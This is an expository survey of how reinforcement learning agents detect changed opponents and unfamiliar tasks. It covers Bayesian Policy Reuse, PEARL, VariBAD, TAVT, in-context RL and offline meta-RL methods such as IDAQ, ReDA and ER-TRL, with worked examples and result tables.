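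Yang and colleagues tested this against six hand-designed opponent policies in a soccer game on a seven-by-seven grid. The table shows win rates, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Agent | Opponent using Bayesian Policy Reuse | Opponent switching among fixed policies | Opponent alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Policy Reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
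| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

The 49.8% is expected, since two copies of the same method were playing each other and neither had an advantage. Bayes-ToMoP did slightly worse against the simple opponent because it took longer to identify that the opponent was not reasoning about it. In a separate test, the opponent switched to a new strategy at episode 200. Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ both detected the change and learned a response, while an older method that could not detect such changes kept choosing from its library and failed.

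### False alarms and slow detection

Each of these alarms has a window and a threshold, and choosing either involves a compromise. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games when it has the right response and 50% against a new opponent, and it raises the alarm when its recent win rate falls below 70%. The table shows how the length of the window affects the alarm.

| Window | Chance of a false alarm at any one check | Games after a switch before the expected win rate falls below 0.7 |
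|---|---|---|
| 5 games | 8.1% | 3 |
| 10 games | 1.3% | 6 |
| 20 games | 0.2% | 11 |

A longer window makes bad luck less likely to trigger the alarm, but it includes more games from before the switch. The agent checks after every game, so even small chances of a false alarm add up over a long match. Raising the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that detection got faster as they raised the threshold to 0.7, with little improvement after that.

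The right balance between false alarms and slow detection depends on what the agent does after an alarm. When BPR+ first faced Bully, detection and learning together took about 60 rounds, so a false alarm could do far more harm than a delay of a few rounds. The learning phase also assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed. If it changes, the new entry in the library may describe a mixture of two strategies.

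An agent can use a more sensitive alarm when a false alarm does less harm. In *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares an opponent's recent actions with the opponent's longer record. If the two differ too much, the agent stops trying to exploit the opponent and returns to a fixed, safe policy. In Leduc poker, a simplified game small enough to solve exactly, the full system did 0.0718 better than the safe policy on average against weak opponents and 0.0126 worse against its worst opponent.

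### A new opponent that yields familiar rewards

No test based on rewards can detect a change that leaves the rewards the same. An opponent in the prisoner's dilemma makes such a change when it switches from Bully to Tit-for-Tat. The agent is defecting every round, as it should against Bully, and Tit-for-Tat copies it. Both players keep defecting and the agent keeps getting 1 point a round, although it could now get 3 by cooperating. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this shadowing.

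They measured the effect in games of 100 rounds with a switch in the middle, repeated 100 times. All three strategies were in the library. The table gives average points per round. "Exploration" here means that the agent occasionally departs from its best response, more often when its recent rewards are low.

| Switch | Agent told of the switch | BPR+ with exploration | BPR+ without exploration |
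|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to Tit-for-Tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| Bully to Pavlov | 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Pavlov | 3.0 | 2.98 | 2.99 |

Without exploration, BPR+ missed the first switch. It detected the second because Pavlov cooperates after mutual defection, which raises the agent's reward from 1 to 4. The last switch is also hard to detect, since both strategies keep cooperating with a cooperative agent, but missing it does not lower the agent's reward. Exploration raised the score by 0.68 in the first case and lowered it by at most 0.05 in the others.

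Watching the opponent's moves helps when a new opponent plays differently from known ones but produces similar rewards. Rizvee (2024) tracks how badly the assumed policy predicts the observed actions. Deep BPR+ also observes moves, but uses them only to rank known opponents. It detects new opponents from rewards alone, so it can miss one that produces familiar rewards, even if its moves are unlike any in the library.

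Observing the opponent's moves would not have helped the agent tell Bully from Tit-for-Tat, because both defect every round as long as the agent does. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out more generally that passive detection can fail because the data contain no information about the change, and a more powerful statistical test doesn't help in that case. The agent has to make a move to which the two opponents would respond differently. *DARLING* (2026) schedules such test moves at regular intervals instead of waiting for low rewards.

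### Adding a task without rerunning every policy

Once an agent has learned a response to a new opponent or task, it has to add both to its library. In ordinary Bayesian Policy Reuse, a library of four tasks and four policies needs 16 entries in the observation model, one for each pairing. Adding one task and one policy requires nine more entries, five for the new policy on every task and four for the old policies on the new task. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* used 100 episodes per entry for its comparison method, and at that rate the nine entries would take 900 episodes. BPR+ fills in the entries by simulation, using its learned models of opponents, but still has to go through all the pairings.

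The scalable method needs only one model per task. The model predicts the reward and next state from the current state and action. These predictions don't depend on which policy chose the action, so the same model works for every policy in the library. If $x_i$ is a state and action and $y_i$ is the result, the probability of a set of observations $\sigma$ under task $\tau_j$ is

$$P(\sigma \mid \tau_j, \pi) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}\left(y_i;\, f_j(x_i),\, \xi_j^2\right)$$

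Here $f_j$ is the fitted model's prediction, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution around it with variance $\xi_j^2$. To add a task, the agent fits one new model to data it collected while learning the new policy. It doesn't need to change the old models or revisit the old tasks. It can also update its belief after every step of an episode.

In two simple domains, about 200 observations per task were enough, while two complex simulated bodies needed about 50,000. On unfamiliar tasks, the method scored well above a library-only agent in four of five domains. In the fifth, a lunar lander, the scores were −25 and −33, both far below the method's average of 260 on familiar landing tasks. The comparison mostly shows the benefit of learning a new policy, which the library-only agent couldn't do. The alarm is again a threshold on average reward, although the fitted models could have been used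 to test directly whether any known task explained the observations.

### Teams that assign an unfamiliar task to the closest class

Sometimes the closest match is good enough. In *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Their method, TRAMA, groups training episodes by similarity, without task labels. Each agent learns to guess the group from its own partial view and uses that guess to help choose its actions. With four army compositions in training, the guesses were about 93% accurate at the start of a battle and 96% after 30 steps.

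Na and colleagues then tested the teams on armies and starting positions not seen in training. The agents assigned each new battle to the closest class they knew. The table gives win rates over 200 battles per method and the best result from three other methods.

| Battle | TRAMA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Training armies and positions | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| New armies that share units with the training armies | 62.5% | 52.5% |
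| New armies made up of a single kind of unit | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Training armies in new positions | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| New armies that share units, in new positions | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| New single-unit armies, in new positions | 22.0% | 21.5% |

TRAMA had a clear advantage over the other methods when the new army shared units with a familiar one, presumably because similar armies call for similar tactics. With single-unit armies, its advantage in win rate almost disappeared. TRAMA did no worse than the other methods in any of the tests, but these results don't rule out harm from a wrong guess. Because TRAMA differs from the other methods in several ways, measuring the effect of the guess would require running the same team on the same unfamiliar battles without the guess.

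The agents' guesses were confident when the new army resembled a familiar one, but had low confidence in at least one battle without a clear resemblance. Na and colleagues suggest flagging a task as very unfamiliar when confidence falls below a threshold such as 50%. That would catch a battle where confidence is split between classes, but miss one that fits a single class badly and the others even worse. The golfing robot became almost certain about the wrong hole in this way.

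## Simulated robots given a task outside their training range

The golfing robot chose from an explicit list of four holes. A neural network trained on many tasks usually has no such list, but its training still limits which tasks it can recognise. Researchers study these limits with simulated robots that must work out a hidden speed or direction from their rewards.

In one standard test, a two-legged "half-cheetah" has to run at a target speed $v^*$ that it can't observe. Its reward at each step is minus the gap between its actual speed $v$ and the target:

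$$r = -|v - v^*|$$

If the cheetah runs at a speed of 1 and gets a reward of −1, the target is either 0 or 2. If it speeds up to 1.2 and the reward rises to −0.8, the target must be 2. In principle, two steps of a 200-step episode are therefore enough to identify the target. In another test, a four-legged "ant" must run in a hidden direction. Its reward is its speed in that direction, so an ant that runs 45 degrees off course gets about 71% of the possible reward.

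Meta-reinforcement learning trains the robots on many tasks so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. The new tasks usually come from the same distribution as the training tasks, as in the definition in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026). For example, a simulated cheetah might train on 100 target speeds and then be tested on 30 others from the same range. An out-of-distribution task is one unlike those in training, such as a speed well outside that range or in a gap in the middle of it.

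### How PEARL and VariBAD infer the task

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEARL, a method that separates working out the task from acting on it. A network called the context encoder turns recent experience into a numerical summary of the task. The policy receives this summary along with the current state, so the same policy can make a robot run slowly or fast depending on the summary.

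The encoder takes a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For each transition, it outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over possible summaries. PEARL multiplies these distributions to get its belief. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the result, which is reasonable when the task stays the same and its identity is the only thing the agent can't observe.

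On a new task, PEARL uses the same shortcut as the agent that searched the semicircle one spot at a time. It acts on a single random guess about the task for a whole episode. The first guess is a task summary drawn from a standard normal distribution. After each episode, the encoder updates the belief about the task using all the transitions so far, and PEARL draws its next guess from the updated belief.

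Training provides no correct summaries for the encoder to copy, so the encoder learns through a second network, the critic, which uses the summary to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the critic's errors. A penalty for moving the belief away from the standard normal distribution discourages the encoder from storing irrelevant details. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder through the critic worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods, and its final scores were 50 to 100% higher in five of six test domains.

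*VariBAD* uses a recurrent network as its encoder, which processes the transitions in order and updates an internal memory after each one. The encoder is trained with a decoder that predicts the rewards and states of the whole episode from the encoder's summary, so it learns to extract information that helps predict what the agent has not yet seen. VariBAD's policy also receives the centre and spread of the belief, while PEARL's receives a single draw from it. This allows VariBAD to act differently when uncertainty is high and to change its behaviour during an episode.

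VariBAD doesn't use the decoder after training. This saves computation, but it removes a possible way to detect unfamiliar tasks, since large prediction errors would show that the inferred task fits badly.

### Conflicting evidence still narrows PEARL's belief

PEARL's way of combining transitions has a side effect. When normal distributions with centres $\mu_n$ and variances $\sigma_n^2$ are multiplied, the result is another normal distribution, with

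$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

The formula for the variance does not include the centres, so the belief narrows by the same amount whether or not the transitions agree. These examples show this for a summary with a single number.

| Distributions multiplied, each with variance 1 | Centre of the belief | Variance of the belief |
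|---|---|---|
| Two centred on 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| One centred on −2 and one on 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fifty centred on 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Twenty-five centred on −2 and twenty-five on 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the belief has a standard deviation of 0.14 around a summary that none of the fifty transitions supported. Disagreement between the transitions makes the product smaller before PEARL rescales it to a proper probability distribution. For example, two distributions centred on −2 and 2 overlap about 55 times less than two with the same centre. Rescaling removes that difference, just as the denominator in Bayes' rule removed the evidence that garden tools were unlikely in any kitchen.

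Scattered readings aren't always a problem. If each transition gives an independent, noisy reading of one true summary, some scatter is normal, and the average becomes more reliable as readings accumulate. The problem arises when the readings disagree because no summary fits. The encoder could reduce it by giving strange transitions a large variance. Fifty transitions with a variance of 100 each, for example, would give a belief with a variance of 2. But the encoder processes each transition separately, so it can't adjust the variance when transitions conflict. It would have to learn to recognize a strange transition in isolation, and training contains no examples from unfamiliar tasks to learn from.

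The narrowing affects behaviour because PEARL explores by drawing different summaries for different episodes. Once the belief is narrow, the draws are nearly identical, so the robot repeats nearly the same behaviour. Rakelly and colleagues tested a version whose belief had no spread on a navigation task that rewarded the robot only near a hidden goal, and it failed. This shows that PEARL needs the spread to explore, but the experiment did not test goals from outside the training distribution.

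The claims here about conflicting transitions are derived from the formula. Rakelly and colleagues didn't measure the belief's variance on an unfamiliar task, and they let the encoder learn its variances, so the figure of 0.02 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for the simulated cheetah. VariBAD doesn't have the same built-in constraint, since a recurrent network can widen its belief when early and late transitions conflict. It may not learn to do so, however, because it trains on tasks where more data normally reduces uncertainty.

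### A gap in the training range

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, tested simulated robots on hidden tasks outside their training range. A cheetah trained on target speeds from 0 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5, then faced targets of 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75. One ant trained in four directions 90 degrees apart and then had to run along the diagonals. Another trained only at 0 and 90 degrees and then had to run at 45, 135 and 315 degrees.

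A single step's reward is enough to show that the cheetah's target of 1.75 is unfamiliar. Suppose the cheetah is running at 0.25. Its reward would be between −0.25 and 0 on the slow training tasks, and between −3.25 and −2.75 on the fast ones. With a target of 1.75 it gets −1.5, which no training task would have given it at that speed. But the encoder always returns a centre and a variance, so it has no way to output "neither".

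The centre of the summary space might still be right. An encoder that has learned a smooth relation between rewards and targets would place the task halfway between slow and fast, and a policy that had learned a similar relation would run at about 1.75. Averaging two conflicting readings could even help. But ordinary training doesn't require the middle of the summary space to correspond to a middle speed. If the cheetah instead runs at one of the nearest training speeds, 0.5 or 3, it loses 1.25 points per step, or 250 over an episode.

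Kim and colleagues found that their method, TAVT, did much better than PEARL, VariBAD and other methods on the unfamiliar cheetah and ant tasks. On the cheetah's missing speeds, it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained on those speeds. They ran further tests with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a goal or push an object to a goal. They divided the space of goals into an inner and an outer region, then trained on one and tested on the other. The table gives average success rates over five training runs and includes RL², in which a single recurrent network infers the task and chooses actions.

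| Task | PEARL | VariBAD | RL² | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, same region in training and test | 48% | 73% | 95% | 98% |
| Reach, outer goals in training, inner in test | 52% | 82% | 86% | 96% |
| Reach, inner goals in training, outer in test | 48% | 82% | 73% | 99% |
| Push, same region in training and test | 61% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Push, outer goals in training, inner in test | 79% | 83% | 79% | 98% |
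| Push, inner goals in training, outer in test | 55% | 65% | 38% | 92% |

PEARL reached about half the goals in all three reaching tests, so most of its trouble there had some cause other than unfamiliar goals. VariBAD did slightly better on unfamiliar reaching goals, though the difference is within the variation between runs. RL² shows the clearest effect of unfamiliar goals. It pushed the object to 98% of goals in the familiar region but only 38% when it had trained on inner goals and faced outer ones. VariBAD and RL² also trained for 100 million steps, while PEARL and TAVT trained for 10 million.

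Kim and colleagues also plotted the summaries that each method produced for an ant with a hidden goal position. PEARL's summaries barely separated the tasks. VariBAD's separated the training tasks but scattered the unfamiliar ones or placed them where they didn't match the goal's direction. TAVT's followed the layout of the real goals. For the cheetah, TAVT's summaries formed a line from slow to fast, with the speeds left out of training in the gap. Most of these plots compress ten dimensions into two with a technique that tends to form clusters, as Kim and colleagues note, so they are better evidence of which tasks the encoder represents similarly than of exact distances.

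### Virtual tasks and how far they reach

TAVT is built on PEARL but gives the encoder a more demanding job. The distance between the summaries of two tasks $i$ and $j$ has to match a measure of how differently the tasks behave:

$$d(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|R_i(s,a) - R_j(s,a)| + \eta\, W_2(P_i, P_j)\right]$$

The first term is the difference between the rewards the two tasks give for the same state $s$ and action $a$. The second is the distance between the tasks' distributions of next states, weighted by $\eta$. Both are averaged over recorded experience. The cheetah tasks differ only in their rewards, so speeds that are far apart generally get summaries that are far apart.

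The method then invents training tasks by blending the summaries of two or three real ones. A decoder generates the rewards and next states that such a task would produce. Two checks keep this invented experience useful. The encoder must be able to recover roughly the blended summary from it. Another network tries to distinguish invented experience from real experience, and the decoder trains to make that difficult. The policy trains on both real and invented experience.

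The blending weights add up to one, but some can be negative, so a virtual task can lie between the real tasks or beyond them. A setting called $\beta$ controls how far beyond them it can lie. When $\beta$ is 1, virtual tasks stay between the real ones. Kim and colleagues set it to 2, which lets each weight range from −0.5 to 1.5 when two tasks are blended.

The ant with two training directions illustrates this range. Suppose its summaries behave like arrows pointing at 0 and 90 degrees. An equal blend points at 45 degrees, which is one of the test directions. The most extreme blends point at about −18 and 108 degrees, short of the other two test directions, 315 (the same as −45) and 135. But when the target is 135 degrees, an ant running at 108 would still earn 89% of the available reward, against 71% if it ran at 90. In this idealised case, virtual tasks help on a target they don't cover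 because they bring the nearest practised task closer to it.

Setting $\beta$ too high can make tasks harder to tell apart. At 3, a simulated ant searching for a goal wandered outside the area where goals could be. Kim and colleagues chose 2 after comparing performance in three of their own test environments, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

Changes to the robot's body are harder to imitate than changes to its goal. When a walking robot's mass varied, errors in the next states generated by the decoder led the agent to overestimate its future rewards. To correct this, TAVT used next states that were 90% real and 10% generated. It still did well with unfamiliar masses, but virtual tasks of this kind stay close to the physics of the real training tasks. Blending slow and fast running, for example, gives practice at other speeds but not at jumping, if no training task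 involved jumping.

### Recurrent agents as belief trackers

RL² has no separate encoder, so it is less obvious how it represents its task. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that its memory holds a belief about which training task it is on. They tested this by comparing RL² with an agent called RL¹, whose memory they erased after each episode and which they told the task from the second episode onwards. If RL² carries more than the task's identity from one episode to the next, and this extra information helps, it should do better than RL¹.

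In one test, the agents had ten tries at two levers, only one of which gave a point. Both agents picked a lever at random on the first try, then chose the correct one every time, for an average of 9.5 points. In the other test, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

Alver and Precup use this result to explain failures that other researchers had reported. In one, a simulated ant trained to run forward could not then run backward. If the agent's memory can only represent beliefs about the training tasks, no amount of experience in the new task will let it represent running backward. Sparse rewards cause a different problem, because an agent that gets no reward has no evidence about which task it faces, even if it trained on that task.

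Both experiments had only two tasks, and the agents trained and tested on the same two. The experiments show that knowing the task's identity was enough to match RL²'s behaviour, but they don't rule out that its memory held other information. The robot arm results also count against a strict reading in which RL² can only choose among its training tasks. After training on 50 inner goals, it still reached 73% of outer goals, which it could hardly have done if it were limited to those 50. The account fits best when the new task is very different from all the old ones.

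Some designs make the list of training tasks more explicit. In *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, the researchers sometimes trained a belief network to name the index of the current training task. Such a network's output can only divide probability among the training tasks, so they gave the policy the network's last hidden layer, which contains more information. That layer could represent an unfamiliar task, but the policy might still not respond to it sensibly.

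### Agents that adapt in context

More recent systems apply the same idea with transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the agent's weights fixed, and the agent adapts by using a record of its recent states, actions and rewards, which is part of its input.

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 87 tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and simulated industrial control. Each training history imitates the process of learning by starting with random actions and gradually mixing in more of an expert's. The model learns to predict the next action in these histories. When it runs on a task, it continues its own history in the same way, so its behaviour tends to improve from episode to episode. The researchers gave the model no task labels and rescaled its inputs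 to make tasks harder to recognise from raw values alone, which pushed it to rely on the history.

On the training tasks, the model performed poorly at first but improved to near the experts' level. With gravity 10% stronger or weaker, it needed more episodes but still came close to expert performance. In the industrial tasks, it trained on settings from 0 to 75 and did only slightly worse on settings from 80 to 100.

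Entirely new tasks were much harder. The model reached 47% of expert level at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inward with a pair of robot hands. It did no better than random actions at picking an object from a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues presented these four tasks as one success and one failure from each of two domains, and concluded that the model could not yet handle significantly new tasks.

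The model's below-random score suggests that it was doing something systematic and unhelpful, perhaps because it mistook the kettle task for another one. It could also have made confident movements that happened to knock the kettle away. Polubarov and colleagues measured performance but not which task the model's behaviour best matched, so the result does not show which of these happened.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the cheetah and the ant again in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*. Their method, S-ICQL, first trains an encoder to produce summaries that help predict rewards and next states, much as VariBAD does. A transformer then uses these summaries to choose actions and estimate their value. All training uses recorded data, and encoders trained on fixed datasets can also confuse the task with the agent that collected the data. To test S-ICQL on unfamiliar tasks, they trained it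 on the lower part of the range of speeds or directions and tested it on the higher part.

The table compares S-ICQL with two of its seven rivals. DPT imitates good actions, using raw transitions as its context, and UNICORN is an earlier meta-learning method for recorded data. Cheetah scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Method | Cheetah, familiar range | Cheetah, higher speeds | Ant, familiar range | Ant, higher directions |
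|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-ICQL | −35.5 | −83.5 | 813 | 665 |
| DPT | −78.4 | −137.3 | 591 | 205 |
| UNICORN | −55.3 | −258.4 | 416 | 367 |

All eight methods did worse outside their training range on both robots. S-ICQL still did best, but its cheetah penalty more than doubled and its ant score fell by 18%. Rankings within the training range were a poor guide to rankings outside it. UNICORN came second at speeds within the range but last, by a wide margin, at the higher speeds.

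The cheetah's extra penalty may not come entirely from inferring the wrong speed. A robot takes longer to reach a higher target speed, so it spends more time below it, and running fast may be harder in itself. The ant gives a fairer comparison because its body is nearly symmetrical, so no direction should be much harder than another. Even then, the agent could score low either because it inferred the wrong direction or because it inferred the right one and ran badly. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the policy a correct summary and measuring how much the score recovered.

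### Does wider training solve the problem?

There is good evidence that training on a wider range of tasks helps. Kim and colleagues ran versions of VariBAD and TAVT that trained on the test tasks as well as the original ones, and both did well in most of the cheetah, ant and walking tests. The robots could therefore perform the missing tasks, and the networks could learn to identify them, but the original training hadn't given them the relevant experience. TAVT's virtual tasks supply some of that experience without the need to build more real tasks.

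This works best when the designers know how tasks will vary. If they expect a cheetah to be given speeds between 0 and 3.5, they can fill the gap in the middle of that range. Covering several kinds of variation together is harder. Ten speeds, ten body masses and ten strengths of gravity make a thousand combinations, and none of them includes a kind of variation the designers didn't think of.

Training on many varied tasks is not enough either. Vintix was trained on 87 tasks that differed far more than a set of running speeds, and it performed much better with a small change in gravity than with an unfamiliar kettle. Polubarov and colleagues point out that earlier work used many more tasks even in toy settings, so 87 may be too few. Hoppmann and Scholz trace the field's move towards much larger generalist systems, such as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. They warn that without precise measures it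 is difficult to judge how far such systems have learned to adapt.

The choice of training tasks also matters. Liu and Zhu, in *Leveraging Explanation to Improve Generalization of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, observe that meta-trained agents usually adapt well to some tasks and poorly to others, even within one distribution. Their method looks for the training tasks most relevant to the poor results and concentrates on those. Someone must first know where the agent is doing badly, and a robot alone with an unfamiliar task may fail to detect this.

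Training on a wider range of tasks makes tasks outside that range rarer, but PEARL would still multiply its distributions and narrow its belief when it met one. A separate check on how well the inferred task predicts the actual rewards would address this directly. Liu and colleagues plan to add such a check to S-ICQL by keeping its decoder running after training and using it to detect when conditions have changed.

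## Agents that recognise who collected the data instead of the task

Trial and error is too slow or dangerous for training many real machines. Offline meta-reinforcement learning instead trains the agent on recordings of many tasks. The recordings of each task usually come from a collector, which is a policy trained only on that task.

Suppose each task is to run in a different direction, and the data for each task comes from a policy that already runs the right way. A context encoder can then identify the task from the direction of travel and ignore the rewards. At deployment, the agent has to collect its own data before it knows which way to run. An encoder that learned to rely on direction will then infer the task from whichever direction the agent tries first, even if that direction is wrong.

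Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the probability of a recording $c$ from task $i$. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$p(c \mid i) = p(s_1)\prod_j \pi_i(a_j \mid s_j)\; P_i(r_j, s_{j+1} \mid s_j, a_j)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the collector's policy and $P_i$ gives the task's rewards and next states. Both depend on the task, so an encoder can learn to identify the task from either. At deployment, the agent's own policy replaces $\pi_i$, and only $P_i$ still carries information about the task.

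Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, showed this confusion with a simulated pendulum that had to be balanced under either normal or double gravity. The normal-gravity collector scored 100 and the double-gravity collector 50. They then tested encoders on normal-gravity data from a weaker collector that also scored 50. Two standard encoders placed these data much closer to double gravity than they should have, and most of the agents balanced the pendulum poorly.

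### Three tasks and three collectors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation*. With three tasks, the example has one state and three actions, and each episode consists of a single action. Each task gives a reward of 1 for the action with the same number and 0 for the other two. Each task's data collector always takes the rewarded action. The agent then gets three episodes on a task drawn at random.

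The table shows what Bayes' rule concludes from the same observation, depending on who chose the action.

| Observation | If a collector chose the action | If the agent chose the action |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1, reward not yet seen | Certainly task 1 | Each task still has a probability of 1/3 |
| Action 1, reward 1 | Certainly task 1 | Certainly task 1 |
| Action 1, reward 0 | Never happens | Task 2 or task 3, with a probability of 1/2 each |

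In the recordings, the action identifies the task, and the reward adds no information because it is always 1. When the agent acts for itself, it can learn about the task only from the reward.

Suppose the real task is 3 and the agent tries action 1. It gets no reward, which rules out task 1. The training data contained no rewards of 0, so the encoder's response is hard to predict, but if it learned to use only the action, it will identify the task as task 1. The policy then takes action 1 again, gets 0 again, and keeps repeating the mistake. Over three episodes, an agent that always repeats its first guess averages 1 point, while one that eliminates wrong tasks averages 2. Someone judging by the recordings would expect either agent to score 3, because every recorded action earned 1.

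The training data are misleading in that the collector's behaviour always identifies the task. After deployment, the mistake looks like biased updating, because the encoder receives an observation that settles which task it is but doesn't use it.

A common safeguard is to train several models to predict rewards and take disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar data. This would also miss the problem, because every model here learns to predict 1 for every action. The models all agree, although the prediction is wrong for two actions out of three.

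### Keeping episodes that resemble the recordings

Wang and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and filter its input. Like PEARL, their method, IDAQ, acts on one guess about the task per episode, but it gives the episode to the encoder only if the episode resembles the recordings. IDAQ uses a first batch of episodes to set how closely later ones must match.

They tried three measures of resemblance: learned models' prediction error on the episode, the disagreement among those models, and the reward the agent got. Reward worked best overall. When the task was to push an object with a robot arm, filtering by reward scored 0.55 on a scale where 1 is expert level. Using every episode scored 0.34, filtering by prediction error 0.31, and filtering by disagreement 0.13.

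Across 50 families of robot-arm tasks, IDAQ averaged 0.73. FOCAL, which trains the encoder in the same way but uses every episode, averaged 0.53. Two methods that received expert recordings of the new task scored 0.67 and 0.68, so IDAQ's filter made up for its lack of expert recordings.

In the three-task example, the filter discards every episode with a reward of 0 until the agent gets a reward of 1. The encoder then identifies the task correctly, but it may still be using only the action, since the agent happened to behave like the right collector in that episode. The filter also throws away the information that an action failed. An agent that keeps guessing at random needs three tries on average to find the rewarded action, against two for an agent that remembers its failures. The agent that guesses at random also has a 30% chance of not finding the action in three episodes.

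The method therefore assumes that the agent can make several attempts and that the collectors were reasonably good, so that high reward indicates familiar data. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues add that on a task outside the training range, every episode may look unfamiliar, which would leave the encoder with no episodes to use. IDAQ sets its threshold relative to the first batch, so it would probably keep the best of these unfamiliar episodes instead, which could be worse than keeping none.

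### Generating data that confuse the encoder

Jia and colleagues give the encoder more varied training data. Their method, ReDA, first learns a simulator of each task from its recordings. It then trains a second policy inside these simulators, rewarding it for producing data that the encoder assigns to the wrong task. ReDA alternates between training the encoder on this data and training the second policy against the updated encoder. To discourage meaningless data, it also penalises the second policy for going where the simulators are unreliable and gives it some reward for doing the actual task.

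On the pendulum test, ReDA's encoder placed the weak collector's data almost exactly where it placed data from normal gravity. Jia and colleagues then ran 21 tests on four simulated robots, varying gravity or joint damping. The recordings for each task came from only one, three or five collectors. When agents collected their own data, ReDA averaged 3,072.5 points, against 2,484.2 for the best of five other methods. When the data came from unfamiliar collectors, the averages were 2,845.3 and 2,189.1.

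The search for confusing data accounts for only part of this gain. In six tests with a two-legged walker, the average was about 1,557 without generated data, 1,881 with data from random actions in the simulators, and 2,310 with the full method. About 43% of the improvement therefore came from more varied behaviour of any kind.

ReDA assumes that tasks differ in their physics but share one reward function, so it doesn't directly apply to the three-task example. When only the rewards differ, designers who know the reward functions can copy recordings between tasks and relabel them. Here they would add "action 1, reward 0" to the data for tasks 2 and 3, supplying the examples the encoder lacked. A learned reward model couldn't supply that label, because it was trained only on rewards of 1. Similarly, ReDA's simulators are least reliable where the collector gathered no data.

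### Removing the collector from the summary

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues change what the encoder is trained to do. Their method, ER-TRL, tries to make the task summary $z$ carry as little information as possible about the collector's policy $\pi_\beta$. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(z;\pi_\beta) = H(\pi_\beta) - H(\pi_\beta \mid z)$$

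$H(\pi_\beta)$ is the uncertainty about the collector's actions, and $H(\pi_\beta \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the summary $z$ is known. The encoder can't affect the first term, so minimising the mutual information means maximising the second. The collector's actions should therefore be as hard as possible to predict from the summary.

To estimate that uncertainty, ER-TRL trains a generator to imitate the collectors' actions, given the state and the summary. As in TAVT, a second network checks that the generated actions are realistic. The encoder then learns to produce summaries for which these actions vary widely.

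On its own, this objective would be self-defeating in the three-task example. A summary that correctly identifies the task also reveals the collector's action, so uncertainty about the action falls from 1.58 bits to 0, the worst possible score. Only a summary that contains no information about the task would score perfectly. ER-TRL therefore adds a second objective, which makes summaries more similar when they come from the same task and less similar when they don't. The approach also needs recordings in which different collectors sometimes behave alike, so that the encoder is trained on examples of the same action having different results. The experiments met this condition fairly well, because the recordings came from collectors at every stage of their training.

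The main comparison used eight families of tasks, with test tasks outside the training range. The four baselines were FOCAL, UNICORN, a version of PEARL trained on recordings, and CSRO, which also penalises information about the collector but estimates that information differently. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. "Recorded" means that the encoder received a collector's data from the test task, and "own" means that the agent had to gather its own data.

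| Robot and hidden variable | Best baseline, recorded | Best baseline, own | ER-TRL, recorded | ER-TRL, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target speed | 69.3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 61.9 |
| Ant, goal position | 82.2 | 29.2 | 79.1 | 49.2 |
| Ant, direction | 51.5 | 8.5 | 54.9 | 27.6 |
| Humanoid, direction | 61.3 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 53.4 |
| Hopper, body mass | 84.1 | 84.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Hopper, friction | 63.1 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
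| Walker, body mass | 43.2 | 39.7 | 61.7 | 65.2 |
| Walker, friction | 60.2 | 49.5 | 62.8 | 58.8 |

When it collected its own data, ER-TRL beat every baseline in seven of the eight families. The ant results are the clearest sign that it reduces confusion between the collector and the task, because its lead there was small or absent with recorded data and large with self-collected data. ER-TRL still lost 27 to 30 points on the ant tasks when it collected its own data. Its large lead on the walker with varied mass must have another cause, since it also appeared with recorded data.

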